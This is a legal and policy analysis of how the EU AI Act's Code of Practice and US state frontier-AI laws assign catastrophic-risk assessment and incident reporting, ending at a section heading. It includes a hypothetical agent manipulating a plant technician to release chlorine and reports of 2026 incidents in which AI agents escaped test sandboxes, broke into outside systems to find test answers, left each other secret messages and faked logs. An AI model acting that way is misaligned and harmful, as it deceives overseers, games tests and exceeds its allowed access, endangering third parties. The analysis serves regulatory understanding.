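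A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the CBRN lot, and its members include SecureBio, SaferAI and GovAI, according to SecureBio (2026). *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes work that includes testing how far AI could help people acquire such weapons and briefing the Commission regularly. The contract makes these organisations assessors of CBRN pathways in general. To examine a particular company's model without its safeguards, they would probably need the Office to use its powers or the company to cooperate.

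The Scientific Panel can prompt the Office to act. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists alerting the Office to systemic risks among their core responsibilities. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members can start work on an alert on their own initiative, but sending one takes a simple majority, which is 31 votes on a full panel. To get information from a provider, the member leading the task needs the support of a third of the panel, and the Office can still refuse to request it. The panel as a whole is therefore responsible for watching for systemic risks, but no member has to examine any particular pathway.

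### A developer that has not signed

A provider that hasn't signed the Code must still assess under Article 55, but the Code's detailed duties don't apply to it. It can choose its own testers, doesn't have to search for external ones, and doesn't have to send the Office a Model Report on release. The Office has to ask for the assessment to learn about it, but has the same evaluation powers as it does over signatories.

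The main difference is that a provider that hasn't signed the Code can more easily exclude a risk from its assessment. It could argue that harmful manipulation, which every signatory must assess, is not specific to high-impact capabilities and therefore not a systemic risk under the Act. If the Office disagreed, it would have to show under Article 55 that the risk is systemic, and could not rely on the Code's list.

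### The state laws: a duty that runs through the framework

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risk only indirectly, through the framework they must publish. The text in AGORA requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that "describes how" they approach ten topics, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using third parties and managing risk from internal use. The act defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document without any assessment would not qualify. Developers must also run any test their framework commits them to.

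It is less clear whether the framework must cover every pathway in the definition. Suppose a framework has thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks but includes nothing on a model that extorts money without supervision. An official could call it deficient because the thresholds must identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and the definition includes extortion. The developer could reply that the act only requires it to describe its approach, and that it has done so. The official's argument is better, especially in New York, where the law adds the words "in detail". But unlike the Code, neither state requires the developer to list risks, so the omission would be easy to miss.

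A developer can also change its framework without anyone's consent, though it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If it deleted a test from the framework, its duty to run that test would end. A signatory of the Code can change its methods, but it can't remove any of the four specified risks.

Neither state law specifies an assessment team or its qualifications, or requires an outside evaluation. The developer's framework only has to describe the internal governance that ensures the company follows it. The framework also covers how the developer approaches the use of third parties, and the transparency report must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could lawfully say so if that were consistent with its framework.

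### What the state offices see

Developers publish summaries of their assessments in the transparency report and send summaries covering internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, but SB 53 does not empower the office to approve an assessment or order another test. All three state laws leave civil penalties for the main duties to the attorney general, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

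The ban on materially false or misleading statements gives the summaries some force. A developer that claimed to have assessed its model for every catastrophic risk but had never looked at extortion could face a penalty, unless it made the claim reasonably and in good faith. But a developer that accurately described a narrow assessment would not break this rule, so the safest way to comply is to claim less, even though that leaves the other pathways unassessed.

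New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services has somewhat more influence. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers need its agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, while in California the developer sets the alternative schedule. The office could probably use its power to write further reporting rules to make developers explain which parts of the definition they had tested for, but not to add harms to the definition.

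Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts but no information about risk, so it is closer to a registration than a licence. The attorney general can seek penalties if a developer fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. A poor assessment is grounds for a penalty only if it also breaks the framework.

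Both offices must review the critical safety incident reports that developers send them, so they assess a pathway only after it has produced such an incident.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

Illinois will require an outside audit of every large frontier developer each year from 2028. The Illinois Act's definition lists the same crimes as California's and New York's, with no separate entry for fraud, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The state receives a redacted copy of the report.

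The auditor checks compliance and does not choose the risks. The Illinois General Assembly's text calls for an audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section", which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements. The audit report must cover substantial compliance, material deviations and internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to test the model. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) accurately describes the audit as "independent verification", but the auditor mostly verifies whether the developer did what it had promised.

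A wider reading is possible. If a framework doesn't cover extortion, an auditor could report that as a material deviation, for the same reason that a Californian official could call the framework deficient. A later clause, on federal rules that can replace the Illinois ones, refers to audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks", which suggests that the audit covers the assessment itself. A court would probably give more weight to the clause that creates the audit. On either reading, the auditor has no reason to ask about a harm outside the definition, such as the pesticide accident.

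### One attack across three categories

Someone gives an AI agent the name of a chemical plant, tells it to stop production, and leaves the agent running. Over three days, it poses as an IT colleague in messages to a control-room technician and persuades him to approve a login. It uses the login to enter the plant's network, reaches the control system, and opens a valve on a chlorine tank, killing 70 people. The agent's developer has signed the Code's safety chapter and is a large frontier developer under the state laws.

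Under the Code, the manipulation step does not clearly belong to the team that tests for harmful manipulation. The harmful manipulation entry covers large populations and "high-stakes decision-makers", and one technician is probably neither. The cyber offence team is better placed to assess this step, because deceiving staff is a common way to break into a network. That team is also responsible for assessing the intrusion if an attack on one plant counts as large-scale. A signatory could dispute that, but the cyber offence entry includes attacks on critical systems.

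The CBRN team could be responsible for assessing the release, since its entry covers chemical attacks and accidents. But that team would normally test whether a model can help someone make or handle a dangerous substance, and might never test whether the model can open a valve through industrial software.

Separate tests can miss the danger even if every team does its job. Suppose the cyber team tests the model from outside the network, where it almost always fails, and the manipulation team measures whether the model can change voters' opinions. Neither team learns what the model can do with a login that it has persuaded someone to approve. If the model persuades a technician in 30% of attempts, gets from the login to the control system in 20% of those cases, and causes a release in 10% of the cases where it reaches the control system, the whole attack succeeds 0.6% of the time. An attacker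 who tried this once at each of 500 plants would have about a 95% chance of causing at least one release, assuming the attempts are independent.

The Code doesn't expressly require anyone to assess the whole sequence, but three provisions come close. Scenarios must be appropriate, and a set that leaves out an obvious combination of steps hardly seems appropriate. Appendix 1.2.2 includes the possibility that one risk triggers another among the characteristics that signatories consider. Most importantly, Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to decide whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, as well as each risk separately. The better reading of "overall" is that somebody must consider how the risks combine, because the word would add little if it meant only a tally of the separate results. The Code doesn't assign this task to anyone in particular, but a chief risk officer who conducts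 the assessments would be the natural person.

Outside the company, the work is also divided by type of risk. Appendix 3.5 requires evaluators with expertise in the particular systemic risk, and the AI Office's contracts are divided the same way. Someone might raise a combined attack at the joint risk-modelling workshops included in those contracts. It may also help that FAR.AI works on both the CBRN and the manipulation lots.

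The state definition covers the combination better because it applies to an incident as a whole, so the manipulation and the release don't each have to fit a category. If the single instruction doesn't count as meaningful human oversight, the agent carried out an unsupervised cyberattack that killed more than 50 people, and the whole sequence is a catastrophic risk. But the developer's framework determines who examines it. If the framework's only threshold is a cyber one based on breaking in from outside, the team can follow the framework fully and never test the sequence.

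| Step | Team under the EU Code | Team under the state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading the technician | Cyber offence; harmful manipulation only if he is a "high-stakes decision-maker" | Whichever team the framework names, possibly none |
| Entering the network | Cyber offence | The team that applies the framework's cyber threshold, if it has one |
| Releasing the chlorine | CBRN, or cyber offence as the result of the attack | Whichever team the framework names, possibly none |
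| The whole sequence | No named team, but the judgement on overall systemic risk probably requires someone to examine it | No named team, although the definition covers it as one incident |

If the attacker had supervised the agent throughout, the Code's column would stay the same. The state definition would apply only if a tank of industrial chlorine counted as a chemical weapon and the model gave expert-level help in releasing it. Otherwise the state laws would not require anyone to examine any of the steps.

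The Code's duties become more specific after the disaster. Measure 9.2 requires the signatory to report the chain of events that led to a serious incident, analyse its root cause, and investigate it to improve the risk assessment. Someone at the company would then have to put the three steps together. California's reporting form requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

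## Checking what developers have assessed and reported

Outsiders have to rely on documents to check whether developers carry out these duties, and the most detailed ones go only to regulators. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework, and a transparency report with each new model. According to AGORA's copy of the act, the transparency report can be part of a system card, the technical report that companies release alongside a model. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

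| Document | Text that requires it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | SB 53 | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| Framework | EU Code | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary |
| Transparency report | SB 53 | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| Model Report | EU Code | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary |
| Summary of internal-use assessments | SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services |
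| Critical safety incident report | SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other officials |
| Serious incident report | Article 55 and the EU Code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

SB 53 also exempts the internal-use summaries and the incident reports from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, using only anonymised and aggregated information.

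### Reading a published framework

Counting the risk categories in public documents is a poor way to compare companies. A signatory whose documents discuss only the Code's four specified risks may have assessed a fifth in a Model Report that only the AI Office has seen, or considered one and filtered it out. Conversely, a framework with a separate category for automated AI research does not necessarily go beyond the four risks, because the Code's loss of control entry already mentions models that create or improve other AI systems.

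A developer's reasons for leaving a risk out would be more informative. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, shows in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) how one document could address both the Code and SB 53. In the August 2025 version, the imaginary developer promises to describe in its model cards which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. A reader could then see, for example, that the company had considered public mental health and why it had dropped it.

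METR marks which passages of its framework derive from the Code or the AI Act, which from SB 53, and which from neither. It does not recommend the framework, and writes that it doesn't believe the framework is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. The framework is still useful for reading real ones, because three of its drafting choices affect which harm pathways a company would examine.

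METR's wording and the Code have different rules for adding risks. Under METR's wording, a developer always assesses the four specified risks and selects others by several criteria, including whether they "stem from" its models' advanced capabilities. The Code's test is whether a risk is "specific to" such capabilities, which is harder to satisfy. For example, harm to lonely users could stem from a new model's persuasive skill even if a weaker chatbot could cause it too. A company that adopted METR's wording might therefore keep a risk that the Code would let it drop.

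Another limitation is the way it sets thresholds. The August version's example for cyber offence is a model that can carry out damaging attacks autonomously, at no more than the cost of hiring human experts. The test is whether the model can solve, with 50% reliability, challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. That threshold suits the state definition, which covers cyberattacks only when nobody meaningfully supervises the model. It suits the Code less well, because a model that cannot finish an attack alone might still give a criminal group the help it needs. METR points developers to existing work on thresholds that measure this kind of help, so one would be easy to add.

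The list of risks also comes from the Code, so it leaves out extortion and theft by an unsupervised model, even though METR meant the November 2025 version to address SB 53 as well. Anyone comparing a real framework with SB 53 can start by checking whether it covers those crimes.

According to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026), OpenAI described in July 2026, shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began, how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code. Such an account can help a reader find which of a company's practices correspond to which commitments. It is less useful for finding a missing risk, since a company has no reason to match a practice to a risk it decided not to assess.

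The critics of the Code's March 2025 draft complained that existing frameworks neglected human rights and child sexual abuse content, but companies may have added such risks since. SB 53 should make such additions easier to follow because it requires developers to publish and justify material changes. The Code requires a changelog, but companies do not have to publish it.

### Which events a developer has to report

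Incident reports offer another way to check, because they concern things that have already happened. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- **Stolen or altered weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and a death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
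- **Loss of control with injury:** a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours and must tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The public can also report incidents, but the state does not have to review those reports.

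The loss of control category requires only one injury, far fewer than the 51 casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk. If an agent escaped its operators and injured a single hospital patient, the developer would have to report the incident. If the agent injured nobody, the developer would have to report it only if the deception category applied.

The EU rules start from a wider list of harms. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition fits Article 55 imperfectly because it refers to AI systems, whereas Article 55 applies to providers of models. The Code's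 Commitment 9 adds some detail through its deadlines, which give signatories two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights), 10 days for a death, and 15 days for the other harms.

Reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to start the reporting period. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, a provider must report what it knows at the time and record what information is missing.

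A "near miss" is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. The Code does not require signatories to report near misses separately to the AI Office, but signatories must take them into account when listing possible risks. A report on a serious incident must also include any connected patterns, such as data on earlier near misses.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity and put the models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents running on the models escaped this environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly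 two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

The break-in appears to meet two of the state definition's conduct tests, because the agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered or was supervising, and they evaded their developer's control. In most of the twelve hypothetical cases, a harm fell outside the definition because of the conduct tests, but here the amount of harm was too small. Nobody was killed or injured, and the financial damage was limited, so three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do not apply.

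That leaves deception, which Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, broke down into three conditions:

1. *The model used deceptive techniques against its developer.* In July it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything or had merely used every available means to solve the task.
2. *This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.* Arnold and Llerena considered this condition arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure cyber skills within a closed environment.
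3. *The incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.* They thought this the hardest to satisfy. The damage was small, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little.

They concluded that California arguably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, and the state agreed. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

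The evidence of deception became stronger in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an investigation. Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is hard to describe as anything but deception, and if OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor its agents, the first condition was met.

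Whether the incident met the third condition remains open, but it is easier to argue that it did than it was in July. The state definition concerns the *risk* of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, so an incident that cost little could still qualify. Hundreds of agents concealed an attack that nobody had asked for, which is good evidence that a developer could fail to notice a worse one. A developer could reply that breaking into one technology company shows little about whether its models could cause a loss above $1 billion. Given the logs, the incident was probably reportable, though the word "materially" leaves a developer plenty of room to disagree.

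Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer may need to investigate an incident thoroughly before it can tell whether the deception category applies, yet reports are meant to alert the authorities early. New York will have the same problem when its law takes effect in January, and so will Illinois, because both states define a critical safety incident in the same way.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He has an obvious interest in saying so and was running for Congress at the time. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrower SB 53, saying it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

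METR and Redwood had no legal duty to examine the break-in, so they were not assessors in the sense used here. They accepted OpenAI's conditions for access. Their examination covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the company had responded adequately.

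### Did the EU rules apply?

The classification is simpler under the Code. The break-in was a cyberattack on another company's systems, so it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach whatever the damage cost. A Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified the Commission, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. That was two days after OpenAI's public announcement, so the company probably met the five-day deadline, depending on when it first learned that its models were involved.

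Papers disagree on whether the AI Act *required* the notification. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

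The strongest reason to think the incident was reportable is that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that the model was available in Europe and that OpenAI therefore had to report serious incidents involving it. A test of a model that customers can already buy is hard to call pre-market testing. OpenAI would have a much better argument for the exemption if only the unreleased model had escaped.

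Even then, there are two arguments against it. First, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test is hardly confined to the laboratory once the model is attacking an outside company. Similarly, Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that a Commission official told Euronews the Act may apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. Second, the Commission's guidelines, as quoted by METR, treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run and require providers to assess systemic risk throughout it. It would be odd if a company had to assess an unreleased model for loss of control but did not have to report an actual loss of control.

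Still, guidelines cannot remove an exemption that the Act grants, and a company that signs the Code but uses its most dangerous model only internally could make that argument in court.

### Other incidents in 2026

The break-in was one of several incidents that year that help to show what each reporting rule leaves out. In May and June, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki for software developers as a message board. Four independent researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Some of the agents tried to get round their restrictions or exploit weaknesses in the site.

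The Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but its spokesman would not say when OpenAI had sent it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls the timing "the whole question", since Article 55 requires reporting without undue delay. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The Commission's confirmation is better evidence on whether a report exists. Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI reported nothing until the press had written about the incident.

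Euractiv focused on RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. OpenAI had not sent the AI Office a formal report by mid-September, and Euractiv inferred that it might be reading "serious incident" narrowly. If OpenAI's account is correct, this was at most a near miss. If the researchers are right, whether it was a serious incident depends on how much damage the breach caused.

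California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that its models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint also mentions foreign government databases that store sensitive health information, which may refer to the same incident. The allegations about this incident include no physical injuries, and a loss of privacy has no obvious dollar value. California's rules would therefore require a report only if the models had also deceived OpenAI in the way the deception category describes.

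The Code's five-day category could apply if the breach was serious. But the AI Act is concerned with harm in the EU, and a provider could argue that an intrusion into an Australian public service falls outside the Act. That argument is weaker for risk assessment, because a model that can get into one country's health records can probably get into another's. The provider would therefore have to consider the event when it next assessed cyber offence and loss of control.

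After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found that its Claude models had similarly entered the production systems of three outside organisations. Meta also disclosed an incident. None of these events triggered California's law, according to Mission Local and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

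| Incident | California: critical safety incident? | EU Code: serious incident or near miss? | Known report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Only under the deception category; the state says no | Serious incident, if the Act covers the test | AI Office, by 23 July |
| German wiki, May to July | No, unless the deception category applies | Arguable; depends on how serious the breach was | AI Office, date undisclosed |
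| RubyGems, May | No, unless the deception category applies | Near miss on OpenAI's account; arguable on the researchers' | None to the AI Office by 18 September |
| Australian government websites, June | No, unless the deception category applies | Arguable; depends on seriousness and the link to the EU | None in press reports of the lawsuit |
| Anthropic's three cases | No, according to press reports | Arguable; depends on seriousness and the test exemption | Commission asked Anthropic for information |

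The incidents in May bear on what happened in July. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that its agents had already escaped. Under the Code, a signatory that noticed those events and recognised them as near misses would have to take them into account when identifying risks. A recital in the Code chapter that the European Commission published says that information leading up to an incident is often scattered and may be lost by the time a company learns of the harm, and it asks signatories to track such information beforehand.

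### Complaints and enforcement

The earliest public allegation of a breach of SB 53 came in February 2026, about six weeks after the act took effect, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated it in releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disputed this and said that a statement in the model's safety report was meant as a clarification. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

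In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and by 1 October he had served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. A public nuisance is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Neither cited law has SB 53's 50-person threshold or its list of model conduct, so the state does not have to prove that the break-in created a catastrophic risk.

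Some of the allegations nevertheless resemble breaches of SB 53. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it tested its models, and SB 53 bans materially false statements about the management of catastrophic risk. The state also accuses the company of ignoring its own internal policies, and SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework. The unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under that law.

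SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant in its lawsuit. If a court counted each of the 80 or so losses of control described below as one violation by each of the two named companies, the total would be $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted every misled customer. The state also wants an injunction and any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

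The state alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Under SB 53, a developer does not have to report losing control of a model, however often it happens, as long as nobody is hurt and the deception category does not apply. The attorney general learned the number through an investigation, and accuses OpenAI in the complaint of refusing to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

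Other American authorities have also relied on general powers. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies over dangers to consumers, and that the attorneys general of 15 states have asked OpenAI for information.

The EU's AI Office has so far used the AI Act only to request information. Its first requests went to more than 30 providers, according to ABC Color. Euronews reported in October that the Commission considered the voluntary disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic inadequate and had demanded details about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. At that point, the Commission had found no infringement and imposed no penalty.

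At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The first annual incident report may not clarify this much, because it could include very few incidents if developers and the state both read the four categories narrowly.

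## Revising the definitions when a new harm pathway appears

Some new harm pathways will fit existing wording. If a future model found a new way to disable its own monitoring, the state laws' test for evading control would cover it without amendment. A pathway that fits nothing on the list will be covered only if someone changes the text or the text already requires developers to look beyond its list.

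### California: a yearly review of which companies count

Section 22757.14, which SB 53 added to California's Business and Professions Code, requires the Department of Technology to review three definitions ("frontier developer", "large frontier developer" and "frontier model") and to recommend any changes they need. The recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The requirement doesn't cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". The Department must consider, for example, whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. It sends its recommendations to the legislature, which would have to pass a bill to adopt them.

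One of the legislature's findings, in AGORA's copy of the act, may explain this choice. In it, the legislature concedes that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. The findings contain no similar remark about new kinds of harm.

Updating the three definitions could still bring some pathways under assessment, because the definition of catastrophic risk applies only to harm involving a "frontier model". Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could guide a novice through making a pathogen. SB 53 doesn't cover that model now, but it would if the legislature lowered the cut-off to 10^25. The pesticide accident would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk at any cut-off.

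An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the Assembly privacy committee's September 2025 analysis, an amendment replaced that power with the Department's yearly report, so even changing the size of company covered now requires a new statute. That fits poorly with Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, in which he wrote that any framework for AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The committee had quoted that passage in its July analysis.

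The first recommendations do not seem to have appeared yet. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of agency reports, showed nothing filed as of August 2026, and press coverage since then doesn't appear to mention a report. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology asked for public comments on the three definitions by 1 June 2026. The Department could still mention a new kind of harm when it reviews "recent evidence and developments", but it has not asked anyone about one.

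*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends the gradual approach. It argues that regulating too early may entrench rules that don't work, that waiting may leave people exposed, and that SB 53 should ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. That is a good argument for the pathways the definition covers, but SB 53 produces little evidence about the others. Developers have to summarise only their assessments of catastrophic risk, and two of the four kinds of reportable incident depend on the same definition. If the pesticide accident happened, the developer would not have to report it to the state, and legislators would probably learn about it from the news.

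### Newsom's November proposals

The legislature may change what developers have to assess without waiting for the Department. On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that a state agency drew up with four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for AI companies, require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters lists further proposals, including a 48-hour limit for reporting critical safety incidents. Neither summary mentions a new definition of catastrophic risk.

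State standards could matter more than a new definition. Under SB 53, each developer writes its own framework. If an agency wrote the standards instead, it could add a new harm pathway to them, and independent testers would have to look for it, unless the legislature limited the standards to catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The Office of Emergency Services would also investigate after each shutdown order and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could then learn from a disaster nobody had listed, if it was severe enough to justify a shutdown.

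The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### New York: recommendations on the whole article

New York gave its new office in the Department of Financial Services a wider task. From 1 January 2028, the office must produce a yearly report that includes "recommended updates to this article, if any", according to the New York State Senate's copy of the amendment. The article contains the definition of catastrophic risk, so the office could propose, for instance, that the weapon test also cover accidents. The report goes to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the two legislative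 committees that deal with technology, but the legislature does not have to act on it.

Section 1429 also lets the office adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed", but the office probably couldn't use this power to widen the definition itself. A rule that added a fourth kind of model conduct would rewrite the article instead of implementing it. The legislature would also have had little reason to ask for recommended updates if the office could adopt them on its own. The best argument that the office does have this power is that section 1429 also mentions additional requirements to "facilitate safety and transparency", a purpose much broader than catastrophic risk. But that passage is about reporting and publishing information, and it gives the office no express power to order an assessment.

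The office could do more by interpreting words that the legislature left undefined. A rule could say that one fraudulent scheme with many victims is a "single incident", which would bring the investment fraud from the twelve test cases within the definition. A court would have to decide whether the statute allows that interpretation. It plausibly does for "single incident", but "evading" could hardly be read to cover a model that misread a sensor.

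The office could also use its power over reporting to address harms outside the definition, by requiring every large developer to publish whether it had examined a particular pathway. A developer could answer that it had not, but customers, journalists and legislators would see that answer.

### The EU: new risks under an unchanged list

The EU Code can cover a new harm pathway without being amended, because its open identification duty already requires signatories to look beyond the four specified risks. Measure 3.1, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, gives examples of ways to find new pathways, including literature reviews, incident databases, expert panels and surveys of vulnerable groups. Signatories must also take account of information from the AI Office and the Scientific Panel, even if it is only released publicly.

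A signatory must repeat the full assessment before each new release and whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for treating a model's risks as acceptable. Such grounds include serious incidents and near misses involving similar models, including competitors' models. For its most capable models, it must also repeat the assessment for the six-monthly update of the Model Report. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a date or an amount of training compute, and may have to widen the assessment if the results call for it.

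A signatory can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and "affordances" (roughly, the tools and access it has) have not changed since the last report. But a new harm pathway can come from what customers do with an unchanged model. In that case, the signatory has to act only if it recognises that its earlier reasoning no longer holds.

Signatories must also assess their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to doubt that a framework is still adequate. This assessment must look 12 months ahead. It concerns the company's procedures, so it might show that the company has no criteria for judging some new risk, but it doesn't replace examining that risk in a particular model.

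Changing the Code's own list is slower. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate the review of codes of practice "as appropriate", with no set date. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter asked the Commission to publish an updating mechanism together with the Code. They wanted regular reviews, "such as every 2 years", which could be less thorough than the original nine months of drafting. They also wanted continuing guidance from the AI Office and emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but only in "very rare and exceptional cases".

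Since then the Commission has appointed the Scientific Panel, adopted rules for evaluating models, and published its study of Commitment 8. These measures make it more likely that somebody will notice a new risk, but none of them adds to the four specified risks or sets a date for reviewing the Code. If the Commission used the two-year interval that the drafters gave as an example, the first review would be in July 2027.

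Guidance may be the quickest way to change what signatories assess. Under one of the Code's recitals, signatories interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The Office could explain how to read "specific to high-impact capabilities", and a broad reading would keep many new pathways in the assessment. Guidance could not create a fifth specified risk, since Measure 2.1 refers to the list in Appendix 1.4. An amendment could add one, but signing is voluntary, so a company that disliked the new list could presumably decline to sign the revised Code.

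### A pathway documented on 1 March 2027

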